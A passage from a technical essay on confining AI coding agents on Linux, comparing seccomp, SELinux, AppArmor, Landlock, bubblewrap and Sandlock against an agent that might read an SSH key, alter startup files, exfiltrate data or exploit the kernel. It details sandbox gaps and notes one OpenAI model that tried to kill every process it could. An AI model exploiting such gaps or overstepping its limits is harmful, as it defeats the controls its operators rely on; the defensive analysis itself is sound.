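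A larger gap comes from io_uring, an interface for fast input and output. A program writes requests, for example to open a file or create a socket, into a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel, and the kernel carries them out. Seccomp checks the system calls that set up or submit the queue, but not the individual requests in it.

Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, notes that the only option for container systems that needed filtering was therefore to refuse the call that creates the queue. Docker's default filter refuses all three io_uring calls, which Docker says is because of past flaws that let programs break out of containers.

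Axboe's change adds separate filters for io_uring. It went into Linux 7.0, according to Leemhuis, who follows kernel development. These filters run after the kernel has copied a request's data into its own memory, where the process can no longer change it. They can therefore examine some arguments that seccomp can't, such as openat2's path-resolution flags.

Installing a seccomp filter does not install an io_uring filter, so a launcher has to install both. Arch Linux's *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)* says that an io_uring filter on a process does not affect queues the process created earlier. Until a sandbox uses the new filters, refusing io_uring is safer, and ordinary build tools can usually work without it.

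Seccomp also misses requests that never enter the kernel. On many machines, a program can read the time from memory that the kernel shares with it, so blocking the clock_gettime system call usually has no effect. A filter therefore can't be relied on to hide the date from an AI system.

### Letting a supervisor answer

Since Linux 5.0, a filter can pass the decision to a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox. The manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* sets out the steps:

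1. The confined process installs a filter and hands the supervisor a channel for notifications.
2. When the filter returns "notify", the kernel suspends the calling thread without running the call.
3. The supervisor receives the call's number, its raw arguments and the thread's ID. If it has the necessary rights, it can also read the process's memory and find the path behind a pointer.
4. The supervisor replies with an error, reports a result, or tells the kernel to run the original call.

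The manual page demonstrates all three replies with mkdir, the call that creates a directory. If the path begins with "/tmp/", the supervisor creates the directory itself and reports the result. If the path begins with "./", the supervisor lets the original call continue. For any other path, it returns an error.

Letting the call continue brings back the race. The supervisor may read a harmless path and approve it, but the kernel then reads the path again from the confined process's memory, and another thread may have changed it in between. The manual page therefore says that notification should not be used to enforce a security policy. It is meant to let a more privileged process act for a confined one. For example, a container manager can mount a disk for a container that could not do so itself. The kernel's other checks still apply to any call that the manager allows to continue.

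That warning seems too broad for a supervisor that never allows the original call to continue. The kernel documentation advises copying arguments out of the process's memory before deciding anything. If the supervisor then performs the operation from its own copy, later changes to the original have no effect. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses this method for network connections. In the /work example, a supervisor could open permitted files itself, pass the open files to the tool process and refuse a request for the SSH key.

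This protection depends on the supervisor's code. The supervisor has to resolve relative paths and symbolic links as they would resolve for the confined process, but it opens the file with its own permissions. If it runs under the developer's account and gets a path wrong, it may give the process the key. Before acting on anything it read, it also has to check that the thread that made the call still exists and is still waiting, because the kernel can give a dead thread's ID to another process. If the supervisor crashes or exits, later calls that need its answer fail instead of running unchecked.

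### Allowlists and Docker's default profile

The example filter is mostly a denylist, which refuses listed calls and allows the rest. *seccomp(2)* strongly recommends the reverse, an allowlist, because a denylist goes out of date whenever the kernel gains a dangerous call or option. For example, Linux 5.2 added a second family of calls for mounting file systems, and a rule that refuses only mount leaves them available.

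Allowlists fail more visibly, by breaking programs. The C library's `open` function used the `open` system call until glibc 2.26, which switched to `openat`. Upgrading glibc could therefore break a program whose allowlist permitted only `open`, even if the program's own code had not changed. Rarely used parts of a program may also need system calls that never appeared during testing.

*Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp*, a tutorial for the container management system Kubernetes, shows how to build a filter for a small web server. It starts by logging every system call the server makes and ends with a list of 54 permitted calls. If the list is empty, the server can't start. The 54 calls include openat, read, socket, connect and write, so even this narrow list would let a process read an SSH key and send it to another machine.

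A list that short would not work for a coding agent, which may run a compiler, a package manager and a test suite in one session. Kubernetes' *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers* advises most users to keep their container software's default profile (a file of filter rules). It warns that attackers can still exploit flaws in the system calls a profile allows.

Docker's default profile is a broad allowlist that returns a permission error for anything not on it. Docker puts the number of disabled calls at about 44 out of more than 300 and describes the result as "moderately protective". The disabled calls fall into several groups:

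- Calls that load kernel modules, start another kernel, set the clock or mount file systems. A container without the matching capabilities could not use most of these anyway.
- Calls that reach the kernel's store of keys, which containers share with the host because no namespace separates it.
- Calls with a record of serious flaws, including io_uring and the call behind the 2014 escape from Docker that relied on CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH.
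- Calls that create or join namespaces.

The last group stops a process from gaining extra capabilities by creating a new user namespace. Attempt (d) then fails if the flawed interface requires such a capability or if the profile blocks the call needed to reach that interface. It succeeds if the flaw can be reached through one of the hundreds of calls the profile still allows.

Docker's default seccomp profile depends partly on which capabilities a container has. If an administrator grants CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the profile also allows mount and the calls that create namespaces, so this one setting weakens both the capability restrictions and the seccomp filter.

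### When Kubernetes applies a profile

Docker applies its default profile to each container unless the user turns it off, provided that both Docker and the kernel support seccomp. In Kubernetes, the same container may run with no filter. Kubernetes groups containers into pods and runs them on machines called nodes, each managed by a program called the kubelet. The result depends on settings at all three levels:

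| Configuration | Filter |
|---|---|
| The container is privileged | None, even if the pod names a profile |
| The container names a profile | That profile |
| Only the pod names a profile | The pod's profile |
| Neither names one, and the kubelet runs with seccomp defaulting on | The container software's default profile |
| Neither names one, and defaulting is off | None |

Kubernetes can apply a default seccomp profile to pods that name none. This feature has been stable since version 1.27, but in version 1.36 an administrator still has to enable it on each node, so an agent's pod that names no profile could have a filter on one node but not on another. Naming the default profile in the pod's specification removes this uncertainty, although the profile's contents may still differ between container runtimes and their versions.

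A custom seccomp profile must be on the node's disk, or Kubernetes won't create the container. A pod that doesn't specify a profile starts without one, and the user may not notice from its behaviour.

A correct configuration doesn't prove that a filter is in place either. OSV's *CVE-2026-61711 affecting package moby-engine 25.0.3-19* (2026) records a flaw in BuildKit, a program that builds container images. A malformed build request could leave the build container without seccomp or AppArmor, though its capabilities remained restricted. The running process provides better evidence. The "Seccomp" field in its /proc status file shows whether a filter is active, and since Linux 4.4 a suitably privileged debugger can extract the filter to check what it allows.

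## What do SELinux and AppArmor add?

A seccomp filter can't distinguish the developer's SSH key from a test file. SELinux and AppArmor check access later in the same system call, after the kernel has found the file, so they can block access to the key while allowing access to the test file. Both implement mandatory access control (MAC), so the administrator sets their rules, which apply even to a file's owner and to root.

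### A check on the file itself

The US National Security Agency presented SELinux to kernel developers in 2001. Several other projects had competing designs, and Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, asked for a common framework instead of choosing one. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting framework, known as LSM, which entered the mainstream kernel in December 2003. Its developers placed hooks throughout the kernel, each just before an operation on a file, process, socket or other object. At a hook, the kernel calls a function supplied by a security module, and the function permits or refuses the operation.

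When the agent's Python interpreter opens /work/test.py, the kernel works through these steps:

1. It follows the path, including any symbolic links, to its own record of the file.
2. It checks for errors, such as a missing file.
3. It checks the file's ordinary permissions against the process's user ID and capabilities.
4. It passes the file and the requested kind of access to each active module that has a function for this hook.
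5. If no module refuses, it opens the file.

Wright and colleagues rejected the system call as the place for the check, partly because of the same race that keeps seccomp from checking paths. By the time the kernel calls an LSM hook, it no longer reads the process's copy of the path, so the process can't affect the check by rewriting that copy. The kernel also copies a connection's destination address into its own memory before it calls the hook, so a module can examine the address without the same race. The hook also covers files opened through io_uring, which seccomp misses, because the kernel calls it whenever it opens a file, whether or not the request came through a system call for opening files.

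Modules can generally only deny access. If the ordinary permission check in step 3 fails, the kernel returns an error without calling SELinux or AppArmor, so a mistake in their rules can't give access to a file that ordinary permissions protect. Their logs therefore omit attempts that ordinary permissions have already blocked. The main exception is the code for Linux capabilities, which is itself a module and can override a failed permission check.

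Root usually passes step 3 because it holds CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, but the kernel still carries out step 4, and the rules for a confined process apply even to user ID 0. However, according to AppArmor's manual, granting a program certain capabilities, such as the one for loading kernel modules, makes its confinement "advisory". A process that can change the kernel can also change these checks, so an agent confined by a MAC policy should also have few capabilities.

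The design also depends on kernel developers putting a hook before every sensitive operation. For example, Linux had no hook for creating a user namespace until version 6.1. The hooks also add no security unless a module uses them, as Smalley, Fraser and Vance point out in *Linux Security Modules*, a kernel documentation page with the same title as the 2002 paper. They also name the file that lists a machine's active modules, /sys/kernel/security/lsm, which a launcher can read before it starts an agent.

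### SELinux compares labels

SELinux gives every process and every file a label. Red Hat offers these two as examples:

```text
/etc/passwd          system_u:object_r:passwd_file_t:s0
container process    system_u:system_r:container_t:s0:c940,c967
```

A label contains an SELinux user (not the same as the Linux user), a role, a type and a level, which may include categories such as c940. For containers, the types and categories matter most.

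The policy lists what processes of one type may do to objects of another. If no rule allows an access, SELinux denies it, as Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* explains. This rule covers containers:

```text
allow container_t container_file_t:file { getattr open read write append ioctl lock };
```

Any process of type container_t may therefore read and write any file of type container_file_t. The rule mentions no program, path or Linux user.

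Suppose the agent runs in a container as container_t, and the container software has given /work the type container_file_t. The rule lets the agent repair the failing test. The developer's SSH key normally has the type ssh_home_t, which the policy doesn't let container_t read, so attempt (a) fails even if the developer has shared the whole home directory with the container by mistake and the agent is root inside it. Attempt (b), changing a shell startup file, fails for the same reason. But container software can relabel a shared directory on request, and a developer who has it relabel a home directory gives the agent access to the key. The standard policy lets container_t use the network, so whether attempt (c), connecting to an unknown host, succeeds depends on the container's network settings.

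SELinux does much less for an agent outside a container. On Red Hat's distributions, a developer's login shell normally has the type unconfined_t, which can do almost anything that ordinary permissions allow. A harness started from that shell gets the same type, and so do its tool processes. Attempts (a), (b) and (c) can therefore all succeed even when SELinux is enforcing on the developer's laptop.

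A type can also be too broad. Red Hat created a separate type for containers that run inside virtual machines, because the program that runs the virtual machine needs rights that ordinary containers shouldn't have. Red Hat's udica tool generates a custom type for a particular container.

### Keeping two agents apart

Types alone don't separate two agents on one host. If both run as container_t and both projects have the type container_file_t, the rule above lets each agent read and change the other's project. SELinux prevents this with categories, which serve only to tell containers apart.

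The policy permits a process to access a file only if an allow rule covers their two types and the process has every category that the file has. For example, the container software might give agent A the categories c1 and c2, give agent B c3 and c4, and label each agent's project with that agent's categories.

| Process | A's project (c1,c2) | B's project (c3,c4) | Files with no category |
|---|---|---|---|
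| Agent A, container_t:s0:c1,c2 | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Agent B, container_t:s0:c3,c4 | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

The 1,024 categories form 523,776 possible pairs, enough for any one machine. Two pairs can safely share a category as long as the software labels each project with both of its categories. An agent with c2 and c3 can't open a file labelled c1,c2, but it can open one labelled only c2.

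The last column is the weak point. Any agent can reach a container file that has no category, because the empty set is a subset of every set. That suits a shared library, but it also means that if someone labelled a project directory without categories, every agent on the host can reach it.

### An AppArmor profile for /work

AppArmor attaches a set of rules, called a profile, to a program, and the file rules use paths. This profile would suit the agent repairing the test:

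```text
abi <abi/4.0>,
include <tunables/global>

profile agent-tool {
  include <abstractions/base>

  /usr/**          mrix,
  /work/           r,
  /work/**         rwkix,
  deny /home/**    rwklx,

  network unix,
}
```

The first line gives the version of AppArmor's features that the profile was written for, and the two "include" lines add standard definitions and access to the files that almost every program needs. Two asterisks match everything below a directory. The letters r, w, k and l stand for reading, writing, locking and creating hard links, m lets a program load a file as executable code, and ix lets it start another program under the same profile. A test runner in /work therefore stays confined, as does anything it starts. AppArmor also offers ux, which starts a program with no profile at all. According to its manual, any profile that uses ux provides negligible security.

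AppArmor blocks anything a profile doesn't allow, so attempts (a) and (b) would fail even without the "deny" line. That line overrides permissions that an included file might grant. Attempt (c) fails because the profile allows only unix sockets, which connect processes on the same machine. The profile also grants no capabilities and no right to create user namespaces. On kernels that support the user namespace restriction, it closes one route to attempt (d), the call to a flawed kernel interface.

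A real profile would need to allow access to more, such as a temporary directory. The harness would also have to request this profile by name when it starts the shell, because the profile isn't tied to a particular program file.

As well as filtering by socket family, AppArmor 5.0 can permit connections to only a single address and port, which no seccomp filter can do. According to the manual, if the kernel or the profile's declared feature version doesn't support this, AppArmor may turn a rule for one address and port into a rule for all internet connections of that type. It then logs no denials for the extra connections it lets through. Debian's edition of the manual lists network rules among the features not yet supported there. Confirming that attempt (c) fails therefore requires trying a forbidden connection on the actual host, not just reading the profile.

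### Paths or labels?

AppArmor profiles are easier to write than SELinux policies. A developer can read the profile above and guess most of its meaning, and it requires no changes to the files. An SELinux policy needs a correct label on every file and a rule for every pair of types that should interact. Container software spares users most of this work by choosing labels automatically, so they face the difficulty mainly when they need an arrangement that the standard policy doesn't cover.

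Labels are better at following a file around. In the table, the agent runs under the AppArmor profile above or as SELinux's container_t.

| Situation | AppArmor | SELinux |
|---|---|---|
| A symbolic link in /work points to the SSH key | Refused | Refused |
| The developer once made a hard link to the key in /work | Allowed | Refused |
| The agent creates a new file in /work | Allowed | Allowed |
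| The developer moves the key into /work | Allowed | Refused |
| The developer copies the key into /work | Allowed | Allowed |

Symbolic links don't bypass AppArmor's rules because, according to its technical documentation, AppArmor computes the path from the kernel's record of the file, and the result contains no symbolic links. A hard link, however, gives one file two equally valid names, and AppArmor applies the rules for the name that the process used. By default, AppArmor stops a confined process from creating a hard link with more permissions than the old name has, but this doesn't cover links that an unconfined user made earlier. SELinux stores the label with the file, so both names lead to the same label.

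A path rule also applies to files added to the directory later, including secrets. Under SELinux, a new file normally takes its type from its directory, while a file moved within one file system keeps its old label. This protects a secret key moved into the directory, but it also causes a familiar problem where a program can't open a harmless file because someone moved it there.

For a single agent on a developer's laptop, AppArmor's path rules are probably good enough, provided that nobody keeps secrets in /work. SELinux's labels are better on a server that runs agents for many customers. Their categories separate any number of containers under one policy, whereas an AppArmor profile that allows /work/** allows it for every process under that profile. Keeping the projects apart then depends on the containers' separate file trees.

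### Enforcing, learning and switched off

AppArmor's complain mode and SELinux's permissive mode log violations without blocking them. An administrator runs a program in one of these modes for a while, reads the log and adds rules for the accesses the program needs.

The method works well for a mail server, which does much the same thing every day, but less well for a coding agent, whose next task may need a different compiler or package manager. A profile learned from a week of the agent's sessions will block some legitimate work and permit any unwise action from that week that nobody noticed in the log.

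An administrator can easily think a module is protecting the system when it has been left in learning mode. According to Arch Linux's manual, setting complain mode globally disables all of AppArmor's protections. In SELinux, an administrator can make a single type permissive, as *container_selinux*, a manual page on the container policy, describes for container_t. SELinux then does not restrict any agent of that type, although the system still reports that it is enforcing. According to Debian's *apparmor.7*, AppArmor applies a profile when a program next starts, so the profile does not restrict a harness that was already running when the administrator loaded it.

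The distribution usually determines which of the two modules a machine uses. Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Fedora use SELinux, while Ubuntu and Debian enable AppArmor by default. SUSE long used AppArmor too, and documents profiles for it in version 15 of its enterprise system, but its newer releases have moved to SELinux. Some distributions, including Arch Linux, enable neither unless the user sets it up. A vendor that wants MAC around its agent on every Linux machine would have to write and maintain two policies, and also plan for machines with neither module enabled.

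### Only an administrator may load policy

Even if a vendor writes the policies, its program usually can't install them. Loading an AppArmor profile into the kernel requires the capability CAP_MAC_ADMIN, according to AppArmor's documentation of its policy loader. A harness installed under an ordinary account doesn't have that capability. Docker can apply its own AppArmor profile because its background service normally runs as root, and a package installed with sudo can also add one.

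Only an administrator can load profiles. If the developer's account could load them, a tool process running under that account could replace its own profile with a looser one. It could also harm other programs, because a profile can apply to any program on the machine, including one that runs as root and may behave dangerously if an expected operation fails. Seccomp and Landlock need no administrator because a process can use them only to restrict itself and its descendants.

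Containers have the same difficulty. *Security Namespace* (Sun, Safford and colleagues, 2018) observes that Linux's security modules are designed for a single policy for the whole machine, set by its owner. The owner wants to protect the host and knows little about the programs inside each container. In an example from Ubuntu's documentation at the time, a MySQL database in a container ran under the container's profile and could not also use its own.

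Sun and colleagues proposed giving each container its own policy. Without further checks, this would be unsafe because a process could escape the host's rules by creating a new container with lenient ones, or a container could write to a file that another container relies on being read-only. In their design, the kernel therefore checks each operation against the policies of the process's container, all of that container's ancestors, and the host, along with any policy that has declared authority over the file. The operation goes ahead only if all of these policies allow it.

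They built a version for AppArmor and tried it on 20 programs with existing Ubuntu profiles. Sixteen ran under both their own profile and the host's with no conflict. The other four, including Firefox and Chrome, had rules that clashed with the host's over files shared between containers, such as those in /proc. Additional policies slowed the system call that maps files into memory only slightly, by 0.7 percent with one policy and 3.5 percent with ten. SELinux looked harder to support, because a host's administrator can't label files in advance for containers that arrive later.

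*SELinux namespace support* (Smalley, 2025) is a series of 42 patches that would let a container load its own SELinux policy while the host's policy continued to apply. Compiling a kernel took about as long as before. A web server in such a container handled about 13 percent fewer requests per second, though the results varied a good deal between runs. In March 2026, Smalley was still discussing with the maintainer of the LSM framework how programs should request a separate policy (*LSM namespacing API*, 2026), so an agent's vendor can't yet count on being able to load one.

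### CrackArmor

On 12 March 2026, the security company Qualys disclosed CrackArmor, a set of nine flaws in AppArmor's kernel code. *CrackArmor* (Abbasi, 2026) dates the flaws to Linux 4.11, released in 2017. Qualys counted more than 12.6 million enterprise Linux systems with AppArmor enabled by default, all of which may have been exposed.

Only an administrator is supposed to load AppArmor policy, but the central flaw let an ordinary user get a privileged program to load, replace or remove profiles on the user's behalf. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, because the privileged program misuses its authority for someone who lacks it. The user could remove a service's protection, or block a service with a profile that denied it everything. Other flaws in the code that processes profiles could crash the machine, leak kernel memory or give the user root access. Qualys also demonstrated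 a way to bypass Ubuntu's AppArmor-based limits on user namespaces.

Abbasi writes that the flaws break container isolation, whereas Ubuntu's *CrackArmor* (2026) calls escape from a container theoretically possible but not demonstrated at the time of writing. According to Ubuntu, an ordinary user on a host that runs no containers needs the cooperation of a privileged program to exploit the flaws, but on a host that runs malicious container images, they can be exploited without one.

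The fix consists of eleven kernel patches. Ubuntu also updated sudo and a similar program, su, to make the flaws harder to exploit on ordinary hosts. The kernel update is the only remedy for hosts that run untrusted containers. Ubuntu's automatic updates install the new kernel within a day of its release, but the machine keeps running the old one until it restarts. A server that runs agents for weeks without a restart could therefore have stayed vulnerable even with every update installed.

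Abbasi rightly stresses that the mistakes were in AppArmor's code, not in the idea of mandatory access control, but a sandbox depends on that code. Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, and for nine years AppArmor didn't meet that requirement on many ordinary machines. The flaws also existed only where AppArmor was active, so enabling it gave attackers another way to attack the kernel.

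Combining AppArmor with other restrictions makes more sense than removing it, because without it a tool process on an Ubuntu laptop can read the SSH key without an exploit. On a host without containers, for example, no_new_privs should have blocked the attack that Qualys demonstrated, which depended on the setuid program su. But AppArmor runs inside the same kernel that enforces capabilities and seccomp filters, so an AppArmor flaw that gives an attacker control of the kernel defeats those as well.

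## What can be confined without administrator rights?

An agent's harness usually runs under the developer's account, so it can't load an AppArmor or SELinux policy. It can install a seccomp filter, but the filter can't distinguish an SSH key from a test file. Ordinary users can restrict file access with two other tools, Landlock and bubblewrap. Landlock is a security module, built on the same hooks as AppArmor and SELinux, that lets a process restrict its own access to files and network ports. Bubblewrap is a small program that uses namespaces to give a command its own, smaller file tree. Claude Code and Codex rely mainly on bubblewrap.

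### Landlock step by step

Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains how a program confines itself. Suppose a harness is about to start a shell for the failing test in /work. It first creates a new process, and before that process becomes a shell, it takes these steps:

1. It asks the kernel which version of the Landlock interface is available. The kernel returns a version number, or an error if it lacks Landlock or has it disabled.
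2. It creates a ruleset, which lists the kinds of action that Landlock should control, such as reading files, deleting files and opening TCP connections. Landlock refuses every action on the list unless a rule allows it. With one historical exception, it ignores actions that aren't on the list.
3. It adds rules. A file rule names a directory and the actions allowed on everything below it. A network rule names a port.
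4. It sets no_new_privs, because otherwise a setuid program could run with extra privileges inside a sandbox it doesn't expect.
5. It applies the ruleset to itself and starts the shell.

The process can add more rulesets later, up to 16 in total, but nothing can remove one. Every process it starts inherits them all. A simple ruleset for the repair might look like this:

```text
control   read, write, truncate, create, delete and execute files;
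          move files between directories; open TCP connections
allow     /usr     read, execute
allow     /work    all of the file actions above
```

A real ruleset would also need a temporary directory and a few files in /etc and /dev. Reading the SSH key (attempt a) and changing the shell startup file (attempt b) both fail because no rule covers the home directory. A TCP connection to an unknown host (attempt c) fails because no rule allows a port.

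The explicit list in step 2 keeps a kernel upgrade from making an existing sandbox stricter and breaking the program inside it. But a harness gets no benefit from a new kind of restriction until its developers add it to the list.

Landlock identifies files by the directories above them, so a process could otherwise gain access to a file by moving it into a more permissive directory. To prevent this, the kernel refuses any move that would give the process more access to the file. As with AppArmor, this check doesn't help if the developer moves the key into /work.

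A confined process also can't use a debugger on processes outside its sandbox. Otherwise, the tool process might take control of the developer's text editor, which runs under the same user ID, and read the key through it.

### Twelve versions of the interface

Landlock first appeared in Linux 5.13, in 2021, and could then control only files. Each later version added something:

| Version | Linux | Addition |
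|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Rules for moving files between directories, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | 6.2 | Truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP connections and listening, by port |
| 5 | 6.10 | Commands to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals, and sockets that have a name but no file |
| 7 | 6.15 | Control over which refusals the kernel logs |
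| 8 | 7.0 | Applying a ruleset to all of a process's threads at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Connections to sockets that appear as files |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP traffic, by port |
| 11 | 7.3 | Setting no_new_privs in the same step as the ruleset |
| 12 | After 7.3 | Use of capabilities and namespaces |

Older versions of Landlock leave gaps that a reader of the ruleset might miss. Under version 1 or 2, a process that isn't allowed to write to the shell startup file can still empty it, because these versions can't block truncation. Before version 6, a process can send signals to the user's other programs. When the OpenAI model tried to kill every process it could, version 6's restriction on signals would have limited it to processes in its own sandbox.

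Sockets that appear as files were a larger gap. Docker's background service listens on one, and a developer with access to it can use the service to perform actions as root. Before the change that Salaün announced in *Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* (2026), Landlock's file rules didn't stop a process from connecting to such a socket. A tool process confined to /work could therefore have used Docker to change files elsewhere, a kind of indirect write that Su and Wen's guarantee doesn't cover.

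Landlock couldn't restrict UDP until the version that Salaün described in *Landlock update for v7.2-rc1* (2026). On an older kernel, a process with no permitted TCP ports can still send UDP packets to any host. An empty network namespace, which Su and Wen used, cuts off TCP and UDP traffic to other machines, but it doesn't block sockets that appear as files.

Version 12 helps with attempt (d), the call to a flawed kernel interface, because it can stop a process from reaching the interface through a new user namespace. In *Landlock: Namespace and capability control*, Salaün (2026) proposed one kind of rule that limits which namespaces a process may create or join, and another that limits which capabilities it may use, however it got them. The guide recommends using the two together.

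Salaün's *Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026) doesn't list Landlock version 12 among the changes for Linux 7.3, so for now a sandbox has to use a seccomp filter to keep processes out of new namespaces. The next kernel is expected around the end of December 2026, according to Phoronix's *Linux 7.3 Released With Faster I/O Performance, AMD Zen 6 Preparations*.

### What Landlock still doesn't cover

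Even under version 12, a confined process can look up the size and dates of files outside its directories. It can also change their permissions, if ordinary rules let it. The developer owns the SSH key and the tool process has the developer's user ID, so the process could make the key readable to other users of the machine, although it can't read the key itself. This breaks writes(P) ⊆ W if a change of permissions counts as a write.

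Landlock checks a file when a process opens it, so files the harness opened earlier and passed on stay usable. The launcher has to close them before it starts the sandboxed process. On older systems it should also close or reopen the terminal, because the process could use an inherited terminal to control other programs running on it.

The network rules can restrict connections by port but not by host. If the developer allows port 443 for downloading packages, the process can connect to port 443 on any machine. The TCP rules also don't apply to SCTP or Multipath TCP, two other connection protocols. A seccomp filter can stop the process from creating sockets for those protocols, since the protocol is a plain number in a register.

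Landlock is small enough for people to read in full, as Anderson required of a reference monitor, though it still depends on the rest of the kernel to call it at the right moments. Salaün reports that the kernel's tests cover 91.6 percent of Landlock's 2,571 measured lines. It has also had flaws, including one, since fixed, that could let a process widen its access by moving or linking files in a directory that had been moved out of its mount.

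### How bubblewrap builds a smaller file tree

Bubblewrap makes files disappear from a process's view, or makes them read-only. It needs to mount file systems to do this, which normally takes CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and it gets that capability from a user namespace:

1. It creates a user namespace, in which it has every capability, and a mount namespace, which has its own list of mounted file systems.
2. It starts an empty file tree and attaches chosen host directories to it with bind mounts. A bind mount makes an existing directory appear in a second place, optionally read-only.
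3. It makes this tree the root directory and detaches the old one.
4. It gives up its capabilities, sets no_new_privs and runs the command.

This command would start a shell for the agent in /work:

```text
bwrap --ro-bind / /  --bind /work /work  --tmpfs /home/dev/.ssh \
      --proc /proc  --dev /dev  --unshare-pid  --unshare-net  bash
```

The first option mounts the host's whole file tree read-only, and the second puts a writable /work on top. An early version of *linux sandbox*, the README for Codex's Linux sandbox, describes the same arrangement. The third option covers the SSH directory with an empty one. The last two options before "bash" give the shell its own process list and an empty network.

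Attempt (a) then finds no key, attempt (b) fails because the startup file is read-only, and attempt (c) fails because there is no route to the host. Without the third option, attempt (a) would succeed.

A read-only mount also blocks changes to a file's permissions, which Landlock allows. But the mount doesn't block connections to sockets inside it, so a visible Docker socket remains usable. Claude Code offers an optional seccomp filter for this reason. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives access to the host.

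Salaün objects that namespaces were never designed for access control and that their complexity can cause security problems. The second objection is hard to dispute, because user namespaces have exposed many kernel flaws. But for protecting files on a developer's laptop, bubblewrap currently closes some gaps that Landlock leaves open.

A launcher can use both bubblewrap and Landlock if it applies bubblewrap first. A process under Landlock's file rules can't mount anything, so bubblewrap fails if it is started inside such a sandbox. A harness that is itself confined by these rules therefore can't wrap each command in bubblewrap.

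### When AppArmor disables the sandbox

Since version 24.04, Ubuntu's default AppArmor policy has stopped most programs from using user namespaces freely, in order to close one route to attempt (d). Bubblewrap needs those namespaces, so the policy can also prevent it from sandboxing an agent.

Anthropic tells users to check the kernel setting kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns and, if its value is 1, to load an AppArmor profile that lets bubblewrap create user namespaces. OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends a profile that Ubuntu supplies, bwrap-userns-restrict. It is already in place on Ubuntu 25.04, but on 24.04 the user has to install it. Ubuntu's profile is the stricter of the two, because it denies capabilities to the programs that bubblewrap starts.

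OpenAI's last resort is to turn the restriction off for the whole machine. The sandbox then works and stops attempts (b) and (c), and also (a) if the user has blocked access to the SSH keys. But this makes attempt (d) easier for every other program, so loading a profile for bubblewrap alone is better.

All of these remedies require sudo. Bubblewrap runs without administrator rights, but on such a machine an administrator has to allow it first. Codex includes its own copy of bubblewrap for machines that lack one, but that copy also needs user namespaces.

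Containers cause a similar problem. Anthropic explains that in an unprivileged container, bubblewrap can't mount a fresh /proc, the directory where the kernel lists running processes. Claude Code has a setting that reuses the container's /proc, which lets commands see information about other processes. Anthropic says the setting considerably weakens the sandbox and should be used only if the container already provides enough isolation.

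### Sandlock: fixed rules and a supervisor

Landlock and bubblewrap apply rules that the launcher chose before the command began. An agent's needs can change partway through. Installing packages requires network access, for example, but the tests that follow may not. Wang and Zheng wrote Sandlock, about 7,000 lines of Rust, to combine fixed rules with decisions made while the command runs. It needs no root access, cgroups or container images.

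Sandlock assigns each rule to the earliest mechanism that can apply it correctly. Landlock handles file paths, TCP ports, signals, and sockets that have no file. A seccomp filter refuses dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. A supervisor, reached through seccomp's user notification, handles rules that depend on values known only at the moment of the call, such as the address a program connects to, the arguments of a new program, or the method and path of a web request. If no mechanism can apply a rule without a race, Sandlock refuses the operation.

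A new process installs the Landlock rules and then the seccomp filter. It starts the command only once the supervisor is ready, so no untrusted code runs unsupervised.

Sandlock looks up each permitted hostname once, at the start, and keeps the resulting addresses. An attacker who controls a permitted domain therefore can't redirect it to another machine later. This also means that a rule can't permit all the subdomains of a site.

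The harness can also supply a function that the supervisor calls when a program starts. In the /work example, that function could withdraw network access when the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng warn against using it to block programs by name, because hostile code can rename a tool or do the tool's work itself. Sandlock freezes every process that shares the memory so that another thread can't change the arguments during inspection. If the host doesn't allow the freeze, Sandlock does not start the program.

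Sandlock can put file changes in a separate layer, which the user can inspect and then keep or discard. With this layer in place, if a mistaken command deletes the source code in /work, the user can discard the deletion. The other tools don't address this harm, because the agent is allowed to write there. Sandlock can't undo what a program has already sent over the network.

It can also split a task into stages with different permissions, joined by a pipe. One stage might read private data but have no network access, while another might have network access but receive only what comes through the pipe. A compromised first stage still controls what it sends, so the designer has to consider what passes between the stages.

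### Ten checks and some timings

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of whether Sandlock enforces its rules. The first four rows below each contain two checks.

| Action | Not permitted by the policy | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Denied | Allowed |
| Write a file | Denied | Allowed |
| Connect to a host | Refused | Allowed |
| Read a private directory from one stage of a pipeline | Denied | Allowed |
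| Start more than four processes | Fails with an error | |
| Use more than 64 MB of memory | Sandlock ends the process | |

All ten came out as intended, which shows that the rules work on simple requests. This was worth checking because a sandbox with a wrong setting may enforce nothing. None of the ten involved an attacker, so they don't show how well Sandlock resists someone looking for a way around it.

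The timings come from a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 computer running Linux 6.18. Redis is a database that programs reach over the network.

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to run a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the rate with no sandbox |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the rate with no sandbox |
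| Network round trip, median | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |
| Network round trip, slowest 1% | Over 33 µs | Over 114 µs | |

Adding only 5 milliseconds at startup is useful because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At that rate, Docker's delay of roughly a quarter of a second per command becomes noticeable.

The Redis result is good, but it mostly measures the overhead of the fixed rules, which the kernel applies by itself. When the supervisor has to handle each message, the round-trip time nearly triples, an increase of 35 microseconds. That makes no difference to a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second, but a test suite that exchanged a million small messages would take about 35 seconds longer.

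Python, make, Node and pytest all ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories. Wang and Zheng leave a systematic study of other tools to future work.

Wang and Zheng's threat model assumes that the kernel, the supervisor and the harness are trustworthy. It excludes kernel flaws, side channels (such as leaks through timing), attackers who already have privileges on the machine, and deliberate exhaustion of kernel-wide resources. Attempt (d) is therefore outside its scope, although the seccomp filter may happen to block it. For hostile programs from many customers on one machine, they recommend small virtual machines instead.

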